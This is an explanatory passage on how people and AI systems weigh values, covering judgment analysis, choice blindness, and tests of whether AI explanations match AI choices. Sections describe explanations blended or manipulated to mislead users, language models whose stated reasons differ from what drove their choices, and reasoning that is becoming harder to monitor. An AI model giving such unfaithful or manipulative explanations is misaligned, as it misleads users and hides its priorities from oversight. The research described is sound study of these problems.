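Learning that a chatbot valued an hour with the family at $20 helps a parent only if they have some idea what that hour is worth to them. Participants in the robot study could check the robot's choices against a price list, but people who want advice about their own lives have to work out what they value themselves. Psychologists have studied how well people can do this since the 1950s and have found several ways they can get it wrong.

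### How well people know their own weights

A researcher who wants to know how much weight someone gives to each consideration can ask them. The researcher can also calculate which weights best reproduce the person's judgments of many cases. This second method, called judgment analysis, usually relies on linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of considerations closest to the person's ratings. If the parent rated 100 job offers, the regression might show that an extra hour of work lowered a rating as much as losing $40 did. Regression was already one of the field's two main approaches in 1971, when Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed it in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*.

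The weights people say they give to facts often differ from the weights inferred from their judgments. *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a study at Bowling Green State University in which 42 faculty members proposed salaries for 175 profiles of colleagues, each containing 28 facts about the person's education and work. Forty of them also stated how much weight they gave each fact. The researchers used regression to infer each person's weights from some of the proposed salaries, then used both the stated and the inferred weights to predict the rest. The inferred weights predicted better for all 40 people.

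Such a mismatch doesn't always mean that people lack self-knowledge. The parent could truthfully say that commuting time matters a great deal. But if every offer involved a 30-minute commute, commuting time couldn't have affected the ratings, and the regression would give it no weight.

People may also recognize their weights more easily than they can describe them. In another study that Doherty and colleagues describe, 40 graduating accounting students rated 160 imaginary job offers, each with 19 attributes. Eleven of them later returned and tried to find their own weights in a table that listed everyone's. Seven succeeded, though each had only a 1 in 40 chance of guessing correctly. Doherty and colleagues compare this to picking out one's own face from a set of pictures, which is much easier than describing it in words and numbers.

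An AI adviser could use this difference. It could show the parent several sets of weights, including one inferred from the parent's earlier choices, and ask which looks most familiar, instead of asking the parent to rate the importance of family time from 1 to 10. Collecting enough choices would be difficult, since few people would rate 160 job offers to get advice about one.

### Priorities that people work out as they answer

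Judgment analysis assumes that people already have fairly stable weights. But many psychologists think that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. The main evidence, according to the psychologist Amos Tversky, is that people give systematically different answers to questions that ought to be equivalent. For example, Hamm's strep thresholds moved when the question stressed harms instead of benefits.

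For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a donated kidney, and heard people form their preferences as they spoke. Participants first said which facts about a patient should count, then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained their reasoning. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether a fact was relevant. One had said that the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then began using it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, some because they wanted to know more about the patients.

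These interviews probably make people look less settled than they usually are. Keswani and colleagues took two of the three pairs from an earlier study because many participants in that study had changed their answers when they saw the same pair again.

Most participants liked the idea of giving each fact a weight, but they could only say that one fact mattered more than another, not by how much. Some also followed rules that no set of weights can express. One participant favoured patients with children but didn't distinguish between one child and two, because the suffering would be enormous in either case. If this person had to set an AI's slider for "number of dependents", no position would be right, because any setting that favoured a parent over a childless patient would also favour a parent of two over a parent of one.

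People can lose track of moral opinions they expressed a few minutes earlier. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. One statement was that large-scale government surveillance of email should be forbidden as a way to fight crime and terrorism. Some statements were on a slip of paper that came away when participants turned the page, revealing reversed versions underneath. When participants turned back to explain their answers, someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

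Participants missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two they faced. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of their original view. Participants noticed reversals more often when they had expressed a strong opinion, but still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at noticing the reversals than others. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have found the same "choice blindness" in many other kinds of decision.

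Careless reading may partly explain this, since a reversed statement could differ from the original by a single word and had the participant's own mark beside it. But the experimenter also summarized the reversed opinion out loud and asked participants to confirm it. Participants caught nearly half of the reversals, so the study doesn't show that people have no real moral views. It does suggest that a user might not notice if a chart comparing their values with an AI's had their own values backwards.

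### Being told what one values

An AI that compares its priorities with a user's has to describe the user, and that description might change what the user chooses. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with invented descriptions. They told each participant that an AI had found that the participant cared more about either patients' life expectancy or how many dependents patients had, and they picked between the two at random. Participants then made a series of choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney, one who would live longer or one who had more dependents.

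The evidence that the AI's description influenced people is weak. In the first study, with 91 participants, the description had no visible effect. In the second, with 322, people chose the patient with the longer life expectancy 45% of the time if they had received no description and 56% if the AI had told them that they favoured life expectancy (p = .056). In the third, with 369, the figures were 40% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling people that they favoured dependents didn't clearly affect their choices in any study.

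The same description had a clear effect when it came from "expert psychologists". In the third study, participants who received this version chose the longer-lived patient 60% of the time, 20 percentage points more than those who received no description. So people can act on a false account of their own values if they believe the source. In 2020, people may not have believed that an AI could know them so well. Users who have confided in a chatbot for months might find its account more credible.

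Some participants in the second study also said whether they agreed with the description they received. About seven in ten of those told they cared more about life expectancy agreed, as did about seven in ten of those told the opposite. The two descriptions can't both be true of the same person, but because they were assigned at random, roughly four in ten participants must have been willing to agree with either one. Asking users to confirm an AI's summary of their values is therefore a poor way to check whether the summary is right.

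In the first study, unlike the others, participants made ten choices before they received the description. When they repeated the choices afterwards, the results were almost identical. The researchers suggest that people had already formed their own rule and stuck to it. The study was small and also differed from the others in other ways, but it supports recording a user's priorities before the AI says anything about them.

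The AI's answers can also sway users, as in the trolley experiments. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted generally accepted norms. An AI that explained its answers influenced participants about as much as a majority of other people did.

### When inconsistency looks like disagreement

A user with clear and stable priorities may still apply them inconsistently. The parent might rate a job offer more harshly after a bad day at work, or forget to consider the commute. Either lapse can make the parent disagree with the chatbot even if both give each factor the same weight.

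An equation from the 1960s separates these causes. It comes from the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to describe how people use imperfect clues to judge something they can't observe directly. Kenneth Hammond, who later helped settle the dispute over the Denver police bullets, applied the model to conflicts between people. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, give the version for two judges who rate the same set of cases:

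r = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√((1 − R₁²)(1 − R₂²))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Agreement, measured as the correlation between the two judges' ratings |
| R₁ and R₂ | Consistency, or how closely each judge's ratings follow a fixed weighted sum of the considerations (1 means exactly) |
| G | Similarity of weights, measured as the correlation between the ratings that the two weighted sums would produce |
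| C | Correlation between whatever is left over in each judge's ratings after subtracting the weighted sum |

Researchers often assume that C is zero, meaning that the two judges' departures from their own weights are unrelated. Agreement is then the product of G, R₁ and R₂.

Suppose the parent and the chatbot rate a long list of job offers. The chatbot applies its weights exactly, so R₂ is 1. The parent has the same weights, so G is also 1, but applies them inconsistently, with an R₁ of 0.8. Their agreement is 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If their weights also differed and G were 0.6, agreement would fall to 0.48.

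The last column below shows how often the two would disagree on whether to accept an offer, assuming that each accepts the half of the offers they rate higher and that their ratings follow bell curves.

| Parent's weights | G | Parent's consistency (R₁) | Agreement (r) | Opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the chatbot's | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Somewhat different | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 20% |
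| More different | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 34% |

The first two parents would reject the chatbot's advice equally often, but only the second disagrees with it about values. Hammond and a colleague called the first parent's situation "false disagreement". They also described "false agreement", in which people with different weights reach the same verdict because one of them is inconsistent.

Real people can be much less consistent than these parents. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which 16 insurance agency managers rated job applicants. Their consistency ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. Two managers at the top of that range would have an agreement of only 0.49, even if their weights were identical and C was zero.

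However, a person can have a low R without being careless. The participant who treated one child and two children alike was following a definite rule, but a weighted sum would fit that person's choices poorly. It would also fit poorly if the parent cared about something missing from the list of offers, such as whether the boss seemed kind. Researchers can check for real inconsistency by including some cases twice, as they did with 25 of the salary profiles, and seeing whether the person rates them differently the second time.

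A low G doesn't prove a value disagreement either. Two people might weight commuting time differently because they disagree about how tiring it is, which is a question of fact. In the standard experiment on conflict, researchers trained two people to rely on different clues when predicting the same outcome, then asked them to agree on an answer. Dhami and Olsson distinguish this kind of conflict from one caused by different values. An "even if" question could show which kind of disagreement the parent has.

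### What happened when people saw their weights

Researchers in this tradition also tried showing people the weights behind their judgments. One of their most realistic tests came after a bitter three-month strike at the Dow Chemical Company in 1971. Three negotiators from the union and three from management agreed to re-enact the talks in pairs. Each rated 25 possible contracts, which differed in length, wage increase, the use of machine operators and the number of strikers the company would take back. They also stated how much weight they gave each of these terms and guessed their counterpart's weights.

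Doherty and colleagues recount that the negotiators' stated weights didn't match their ratings very closely. The negotiators also misunderstood their counterparts' priorities, although they had dealt with each other for years and felt sure they understood them. Two of the three pairs then saw graphs of the weights that each side's ratings implied, and all three tried to agree on a rating for every contract. Dhami and Olsson say such feedback can help people reduce a conflict faster. This re-enactment is thin evidence because it compared two pairs with one, but the participants had opposing interests, not just different theories about which clue to use.

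Hammond and his colleague Berndt Brehmer built the same idea into a computer program called POLICY. It let people display their weights, compare them with someone else's, change them and see how much of the conflict would disappear. This is close to what Mirsky and colleagues want from an AI's explanation, except that POLICY also worked out the user's weights.

People need this help partly because their disagreements can outlast the difference in weights that caused them. Brehmer found that when two people try to reach agreement, they tend to abandon their old weights faster than they learn to apply new ones. Their weights become more alike, but their judgments become less consistent, so they go on disagreeing about individual cases. Neither can find a pattern in the other's judgments, and they may start to suspect bad motives. Similarly, if the parent's own judgments varied from day to day,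 a chatbot's advice could seem to favour employers on some days and families on others, and the parent might wrongly accuse it of a hidden agenda.

### Discussing each consideration with an AI

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built an interface in which the user and the AI both rate every consideration, then discuss where they differ. Their 153 participants had all been admitted to an American graduate programme. Each participant predicted whether a university would admit each of four applicants. One group used the new interface, another made a prediction and then saw the AI's prediction with a feature attribution, and a third had no AI.

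Participants in the first group moved a slider for each attribute, such as grades or recommendation letters, to show how many percentage points it added to or subtracted from the applicant's chances. The AI's sliders then appeared next to theirs. A chatbot pointed out gaps of 15 points or more and invited participants to defend their view, question the AI's or change their rating. A language model wrote the chatbot's messages, but the opinions and evidence in them came from a separate prediction model and that model's training data.

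The AI could change its ratings too. Its new rating was an average of its old one and the user's:

new rating = [(1 − U) × AI's rating + S × user's rating] ÷ (1 − U + S)

U is the AI's uncertainty about its prediction and S is the strength of the user's argument, as scored by the language model. Both range from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI takes off 4 points because an applicant comes from Asia, and the user thinks it should take off none. If U and S are both 0.5, the AI will now take off 2 points.

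Such a compromise makes sense for a factual question, like how much the university cares about grades, but less sense for a value disagreement. A user who thinks an applicant's country shouldn't count at all has no reason to be satisfied with half the penalty, and their priorities should matter even if they can't argue well for them. The shrinking gap could also make them think that they and the AI now have the same values.

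The discussions did help people tell right advice from wrong advice. In the d′ values below, following right advice again counts as a hit and following wrong advice counts as a false alarm.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 71% | 65% | 0.17 |
| Side-by-side ratings and discussion | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

Participants who discussed their ratings made 59.8% of their decisions correctly, compared with 52.4% of those who saw only the attribution. They also spent about four minutes on each decision rather than half a minute, and they trusted the AI less. Ma and colleagues had chosen hard cases on which the AI was right only about half the time. Participants who discussed the cases barely moved towards the AI's estimates, and that reluctance might reduce their accuracy more if the AI were more accurate.

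The best evidence about values comes from the conversations. The AI's training data led it to add 11 points for applicants from the United States and take off 4 for applicants from Asia. Fifteen of the 48 participants in the discussion group questioned this. One asked, "Why does their country matter?" and added that the penalty could seem racist. The chatbot would not normally have raised country with someone who gave it no weight, because it did not point out gaps as small as 4 or 11 points. These participants may have spotted the penalty by comparing the sliders themselves.

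The researchers had no conversations to examine from the other groups, so they could not rule out that a plain attribution would have exposed the penalty just as well. The task also gave participants no proper way to record the objection, because it asked them to predict whom a university would admit, not whom it should admit. Someone who believed that the university favoured Americans should have agreed with the AI's rating, however unfair they found it. Recording a value disagreement would have required a second row of sliders for how much each attribute ought to count.

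### Showing writers an AI's values

An AI can also present its values once, before the user starts work, instead of rating the considerations in every decision. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested this with 149 people from India and the United States in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. Each participant wrote two short texts, such as a description of a favourite food and an email asking a boss for leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept by pressing a key.

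To describe the AI's values, the researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. They put its typical answers in a bar chart. The chart showed, for example, that family and work were very important to the AI and politics wasn't important at all. Participants saw one of four things before they wrote:

| Before writing | Share of the text written by the AI |
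|---|---|
| No chart | 36.4% |
| Chart of the AI's values | 23.8% |
| Survey of their own values, then the AI's chart | 29.7% |
| Survey of their own values, then a chart comparing the two | 32.2% |

Only the group that saw the AI's chart without first answering the survey relied on the AI significantly less than the group with no chart. The side-by-side comparison did no better than the simpler charts, although Gao and colleagues had expected it to work best.

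Even the main result is uncertain. A test of all four groups together found no significant difference in reliance (p = .127). The test that did find one counted each participant's two texts separately, but someone who relied on the AI for the first would probably do so for the second. If each participant had relied on it equally in both, the result would not have met the researchers' threshold for significance.

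If the chart did reduce reliance, it may have worked as a general warning. People who had just learned that an AI has values might well have decided to write more of the text themselves, without noticing any particular difference from their own values. Everyone saw the same bars for the AI, whether or not they shared its values. The suggestions also contained little to object to. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare all 21,557 suggestions with the 15 values in the chart. Most suggestions were neutral towards each value, and fewer than 1% contradicted any one of them. About 30% supported the importance of family, but few people would reject a suggestion for that reason.

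One finding, however, suggests that people may have noticed value differences and reacted to them. Among people who saw a chart, those whose survey answers differed more from the AI's relied less on the AI, especially if they differed on social questions such as the importance of friends and work. But Indian participants relied on the AI far more than Americans did (44% of the text compared with 18%), and the analysis didn't take nationality into account. If Indian participants' answers were also closer to GPT-4o's, that could explain the link. Also, the people who saw the chart first didn't answer the survey until after they had written with the AI, which may have influenced their answers.

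The researchers could check this with data they already have, because the group without a chart also took the survey. If people in that group whose values differed from the AI's also relied on it less, the chart can't be the reason.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the side-by-side comparison may have made the AI seem more human, and so more trustworthy, or may have oversimplified people's values. It may also have reassured people who saw that the AI's priorities, like their own, included family and friends. If it also made people with different values rely on the AI less, the two effects could cancel out in the average, as they could with complaints about the storage software.

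A better experiment would give the assistant values that show in its suggestions, as Park and colleagues did with their advisers. One group would see an accurate chart of those values, and another would see a chart of different ones. Afterwards, all participants would say whether the assistant's priorities matched their own. If both groups relied on the assistant equally little, the chart would be working only as a warning.

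## Checking stated reasons against what the AI chooses

Gao and colleagues based their chart for writers on GPT-4o's answers to survey questions, but those answers may not match the values behind the text it suggests. Any explanation that a user compares with their own priorities may have the same problem. If the chatbot's explanation puts family first, but its advice gave the evenings little weight, the parent will find no disagreement. People are also poor at judging from an explanation alone whether it is faithful. They can learn more by checking the stated reasons against what the AI recommends in other cases.

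### Explanations tailored to the user

Designers have a reason to make explanations match the way each user thinks, since familiar reasoning is easier to follow. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested how this affects decisions. Their 167 participants first decided some cases alone, which let the researchers estimate how much each person relied on each criterion. They then judged 50 further cases, both before and after seeing the AI's prediction and an explanation. The researchers never altered the predictions, but they blended the criteria in the explanations:

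criteria shown = α × user's criteria + (1 − α) × AI's criteria

The explanation shows the AI's criteria when α is 0, presents the user's own criteria as the AI's when α is 1, and blends the two in between. Participants saw ten cases at each of five values of α from 0 to 1, and didn't know about the blending.

When participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, they agreed with the AI significantly more often once α reached 0.75. When they predicted whether someone would want a second date, agreement rose even at an α of 0.25. When they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, the blending didn't significantly change their decisions, but it raised their trust and satisfaction.

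Such tailoring makes it harder for users to notice that the AI's weights differ from their own. They notice by seeing a gap between the AI's stated criteria and theirs, and blending shrinks that gap to (1 − α) times its real size, so it hides more when the real gap is larger. With α at 0.75, the chatbot's $20 for an hour with the family would appear as $42.50, and a parent who values that hour at $50 would see a gap of $7.50 instead of $30. The chatbot would still advise taking the job.

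A careful parent could still notice that this particular explanation contradicts the advice, because 500 hours at $42.50 an hour are worth $21,250, which is more than the $15,000 raise. The parent could not do this calculation with a chart that only rated family time as "very important".

The experiment measured agreement and trust, but didn't test whether people missed a difference in values. In the income task, a person's criteria are mostly beliefs about what high earners have in common, so a gap between those criteria and the AI's would be a factual disagreement. But the arithmetic of blending is the same for factual and value disagreements.

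After learning about the blending, 71.8% of participants objected to it in the high-stakes setting, and 95.2% said users should be told. Disclosure would stop users from treating a match as evidence that the AI shares their values, but they still wouldn't know what its values are. Yang and colleagues recommend combining disclosure with a way for users to verify the explanation.

### Manipulated explanations

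A company could also alter explanations to hide something. In 2020, Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that hand-made changes to explanations, such as leaving out sensitive inputs, can mislead people into trusting a model (reported by Li and Yin, 2024, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*). For example, if the chart leaves out a penalty for being female, a loan officer who would reject any such penalty can't object to it.

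Li and Yin automated the manipulation. They recorded how 272 people responded to AI predictions with feature attributions, and trained a model to predict those responses. To generate attributions for other participants, their software started with random scores and adjusted them until the model predicted that a person would make the decision the researchers wanted. The scores only had to add up to the AI's actual recommendation, so they could misrepresent everything else about how the AI had reached it.

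In one set of experiments, the researchers manipulated attributions to try to make people's decisions less fair, for example by pushing participants to predict high incomes for men and low incomes for women. On one of two measures of fairness, participants who saw the manipulated attributions made significantly less fair decisions than those who saw standard ones in three of four tasks. The result in the fourth task fell just short of significance.

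Participants rated the manipulated explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally didn't notice anything wrong. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't ask participants whether the explanations seemed suspicious, and each participant saw only one kind. But the ratings show that a company can't verify that its explanations are faithful by asking users how transparent they seem.

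The researchers also used the method to steer people towards decisions that were more likely to be correct, and accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. An unfaithful explanation can therefore do well in an experiment that measures accuracy, even though it would mislead anyone who used it to learn the AI's priorities.

### Whether a language model's reasons match its choices

Language models usually write their own explanations, so an explanation can be unfaithful even if no one has altered it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a way to check for this. In its example, a model judges the sentence "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" and explains that staying late seems generous. The researchers then add the word "secretly". If the model's judgment changes, a faithful explanation of the new judgment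 should mention the secrecy.

Results from other tests are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations helped other models predict what it would do in similar cases. The best models' explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own answer to a question about it would change. The edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. This is encouraging for the parent, who could ask the chatbot what changes to the job would make it advise against accepting.

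Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the reasons models give for rejecting an option. Small open models answered factual questions by choosing among several candidates, such as films, each with a short profile. They then named a candidate they had ruled out and said what its profile lacked. In about a third of the specific complaints, the profile contained the fact the model said was missing.

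When the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one run with three models, this moved the choice towards the rejected candidate more than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The difference wasn't statistically significant with three other models, or when the first three chose among six candidates instead of four. A user therefore couldn't rely on the missing fact to affect the choice.

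These findings are compatible, because explanations can improve predictions on average and still misstate what decided a particular case. Written reasoning may also become less useful as a check. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning and other properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Stated and inferred weights

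The most direct evidence about weights comes from *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), which used much the same method as judgment analysis in psychology. Language models made thousands of choices between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how reliably patients take the drug). Each option was better on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a tradeoff. The models also named the attribute that had mattered most.

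The researchers used regression to find the weights that best fitted each model's choices:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each d is the number of levels by which drug A beats drug B on one attribute, and each β is the weight of that attribute. The constant β₀ allows for a habit of favouring whichever option comes first. Suppose the weights are as follows and β₀ is zero:

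| Attribute | Weight (β) | A's advantage (d) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 2.0 | +1 | +2.0 |
| Durability | 0.8 | +2 | +1.6 |
| Safety | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Adherence | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2.1, which corresponds to an 89% chance of choosing drug A. Efficacy contributes most, so an explanation based on efficacy is correct by this measure.

The inferred weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices in new cases, but the attribute that a model named matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time. The match rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software choices to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policy choices when it reasoned before answering. Reasoning first improved the match for three of the four model families. These were small models, and larger ones may describe their choices better.

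Some mismatches were near ties, where the top two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. In the example above, a model that named durability would be only slightly wrong. The stated and inferred attributes differed in 42% of cases where the top two contributions were closest and in 11% of cases where they were furthest apart. A stated reason is therefore most reliable when one attribute clearly decided the choice.

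Freedman and Toni also checked whether the stated or the inferred attribute affected the model's choice more when the two didn't match. Across 314 such cases, hiding the inferred attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, while hiding the stated one changed it 36% of the time. The inferred weights were the better guide, as they were for the faculty members who proposed salaries for their colleagues.

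As with people, inferred weights can reflect beliefs as well as values. A model might give safety a low weight only because it predicts few side effects.

### The values that models profess

A person might instead ask a chatbot what it values in general. Researchers compare these "stated preferences" with the "revealed preferences" that a model's choices imply. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models a 40-question version of Schwartz's values questionnaire and 3,000 realistic dilemmas. The models' stated values and the values implied by their choices had an average correlation of only 0.32. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41, so the weak link isn't unique to AI models.

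The differences partly follow a pattern. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found that when models faced concrete conflicts, they tended to give less priority to abstract values about society as a whole and more to practical and personal values. A label for a medical AI, like the ones Kohane's group proposed, could therefore mislead if its makers filled it in from the AI's answers to a questionnaire.

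But the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, first from questions about which of two values mattered more and then from dilemmas. The two rankings often matched poorly when the models had to pick a side every time, but they matched much better when the general questions let the models call two values equal or answer "depends". For one version of Llama 3.1, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Forcing a choice had apparently produced preferences where the models had no settled ones.

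When models could answer "depends" in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time. Their few remaining choices were a poor basis for a ranking, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A user who asks a chatbot to choose between family and career "in general" might likewise get a confident answer that barely predicts its advice about a particular job.

Instructing a model to follow its professed values didn't reliably help either. When Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own ranking of values before the dilemmas, its choices often matched the ranking less well than they had without it. They cite an earlier study in which such instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. The parent may do better to give the chatbot one specific instruction, such as how much money an hour with the family is worth, and then check whether its advice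 follows that instruction.

### Finding where the recommendation flips

The parent can learn the chatbot's weights without asking it to describe them, by changing one number in the job offer, keeping everything else the same, and seeing when the advice changes. In the example below, the raise stays at $15,000 while the parent varies the extra hours. After getting one "accept" and one "refuse", the parent repeatedly tries a new number about halfway between the highest accepted and the lowest refused.

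| Extra hours a year | Chatbot's advice | Implied value of an hour with the family |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Accept | Less than $30.00 |
| 1,100 | Refuse | More than $13.64 |
| 800 | Refuse | More than $18.75 |
| 650 | Accept | Less than $23.08 |
| 725 | Accept | Less than $20.69 |
| 760 | Refuse | More than $19.74 |

The chatbot's answers to six questions show that it values the hour at about $20. A parent who values it at $50 could have detected the disagreement after the first question, while someone who values it at $22 would have needed five.

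The parent should also vary the raise while keeping the hours fixed at 500. If the chatbot values each hour at $20, its advice should flip at a raise of $10,000. If the advice flips at $12,500 instead, which implies $25 an hour, the chatbot doesn't apply one fixed price. Varying the raise may also work better than varying the hours. An extra 1,100 hours a year is about 22 hours a week, and the chatbot might advise against that because it predicts exhaustion, which is a factual judgment. A smaller raise has fewer such side effects.

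A single flip can also be an accident. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and that asking for an explanation may itself change the decision. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) found that a minor change to a question's format could often reverse a model's choice. The parent should ask each question several times in slightly different words, and look for the point where the chatbot recommends the job about half the time.

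Often the parent only wants to know whether the chatbot's weights are close to their own. Brown and colleagues (2021) called this problem "value alignment verification" and looked for a small set of questions that would let a person check whether a machine's values match theirs. For the parent, two questions would be enough. A chatbot that refuses 500 extra hours for $22,500 but accepts them for $27,500 values an hour at between $45 and $55. This check works only if the parent knows what value they put on an hour themselves.

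### Many considerations and changing weights

The accounting students who rated job offers saw 19 attributes, not just pay and hours. Finding how much pay the chatbot would trade for each of the other 18 would take 108 questions, at six questions each. Software could ask them all in minutes, but the parent would have to compare 18 trade-offs with their own. If the weight of one attribute depended on another, as when a long commute matters more in a job with long hours, the software would also have to test combinations, and 19 attributes form 171 pairs.

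Checking stated reasons against choices is harder still if the weight an AI gives each consideration changes with the situation. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) studies choices between a cheaper product and a better one, such as two jams, and lets the weights on price and quality vary with context. Its underlying theory predicts that a model will choose the more expensive product more often when the purchase is presented as a pleasure rather than as something practical.

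Averaging over situations can then give a consistent but false result. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that pooling a model's moral choices produced a consistent ordering that matched none of the separate sets of choices. Suppose the chatbot values an hour with the family at $10 when a question mentions a mortgage and at $40 when it mentions a new baby. The average is $25, so a parent who values the hour at $25 in both situations would conclude that they agree with the chatbot, even though they disagree with it in each. Testing the chatbot on cases close to the parent's own avoids this problem, but the parent learns less about its other advice.

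### Robots that reveal their objectives

Researchers in robotics have studied a similar problem, because people who work with a robot need to know what it is trying to achieve. Its reward function assigns a score to each outcome, often by adding up weighted considerations. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, divide explanations of reward functions into those that describe the weights and those that show behaviour:

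| Explanation | What the user has to do | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Work out how they combine in each situation | Too many considerations, or ones with no clear meaning |
| The most important weights | Judge the robot from a partial list | The list may omit what this user cares about |
| Broader concepts that combine several considerations | Interpret the concepts | A combined weight can hide a tradeoff within it |
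| The robot's best and worst behaviour | Infer the weights from examples | A few examples may not show what happens elsewhere |
| Important moments from its behaviour | Infer the weights from its choices | The moments may not include the relevant tradeoff |
| Rewards divided by objective | Compare the parts for each action | A part combines a forecast with a weight |

The paper predicts that descriptions of the weights will work better for simple tasks, and examples of behaviour for complex ones. It proposes an experiment to test this but reports no results.

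It also proposes ways to measure whether people have understood a robot's priorities. In one, a person describes in their own words what the robot considers and how it ranks those considerations. The score is the number of items that the person's list shares with the robot's, divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. For example, if a robot puts collisions first, then time, then intrusiveness, its list has six items, made up of three considerations and three pairwise rankings. Someone who mentions only time and collisions, and thinks time comes first, gets two items right. Their incorrect ranking brings the total to seven distinct items, so they score 2/7, or 0.29.

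Examples teach people more if the robot chooses them well. People can learn much more about how a car trades speed against safety by watching it behind a slow cyclist than on an empty road. Sanneman and Shah describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2019), in which software chose demonstrations to help people work out a robot's objective. One version modelled people as drawing exact conclusions from what they saw, and others modelled them as reasoning approximately. Participants then had to identify the behaviour that best met the robot's objective. Huang and colleagues assumed that participants already knew which considerations the robot used. A user who didn't know that a car also tries to save fuel might mistake slow driving for caution.

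*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) shows users two courses of action side by side, with the reward for each. In its example, a car earns an average reward of 4 for driving straight and would have earned 2 for swerving towards the other lane. The user can guess that the reward function penalizes swerving, but it might instead penalize being near the other lane, and the user can't tell which from a single pair. The software therefore looks for pairs in which the two courses of action are short and similar to each other, and which differ from earlier pairs.

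Wehner and colleagues tested these explanations on a neural network that stood in for a human. After training on the pairs, the network predicted the rewards for new behaviour better, though not perfectly. A network can learn from a thousand examples, but a person might lose interest long before that, so the result doesn't show how much a person would learn from ten.

### Robots that ask about a consideration

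A robot can also say which of the user's priorities it doesn't know. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person always keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, so it says it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind.

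The researchers tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm. In one condition the robot named the consideration it was unsure about, in another it showed what it had learned so far, and in a third it only asked for more demonstrations. On average, the robot's grasp of the task improved slightly in the first condition, by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the best possible performance, and fell slightly in the other two. The robot also gave extra weight to what the new demonstrations showed about the consideration it had named, so the gain may not come from the explanation alone.

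In this approach the AI adapts to the user, so the user doesn't have to work out how it weighs different considerations. Before recommending anything, a chatbot could similarly tell the parent that it doesn't know how much they mind the extra hours. That would reveal the tradeoff even to a parent who had no price in mind.

The method depends on the AI having the right list of considerations. In the study with people, the robot always named the right consideration, and the researchers had told participants about all four goals and reminded them before each condition. In simulations with irrelevant objects on the table, the researchers used GPT-5.2 to choose which considerations a typical person would think necessary. That is sensible for carrying coffee, but a filter based on typical people could remove the consideration that the AI should ask about when a user has unusual priorities, and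 such users are especially likely to disagree with the AI about values.
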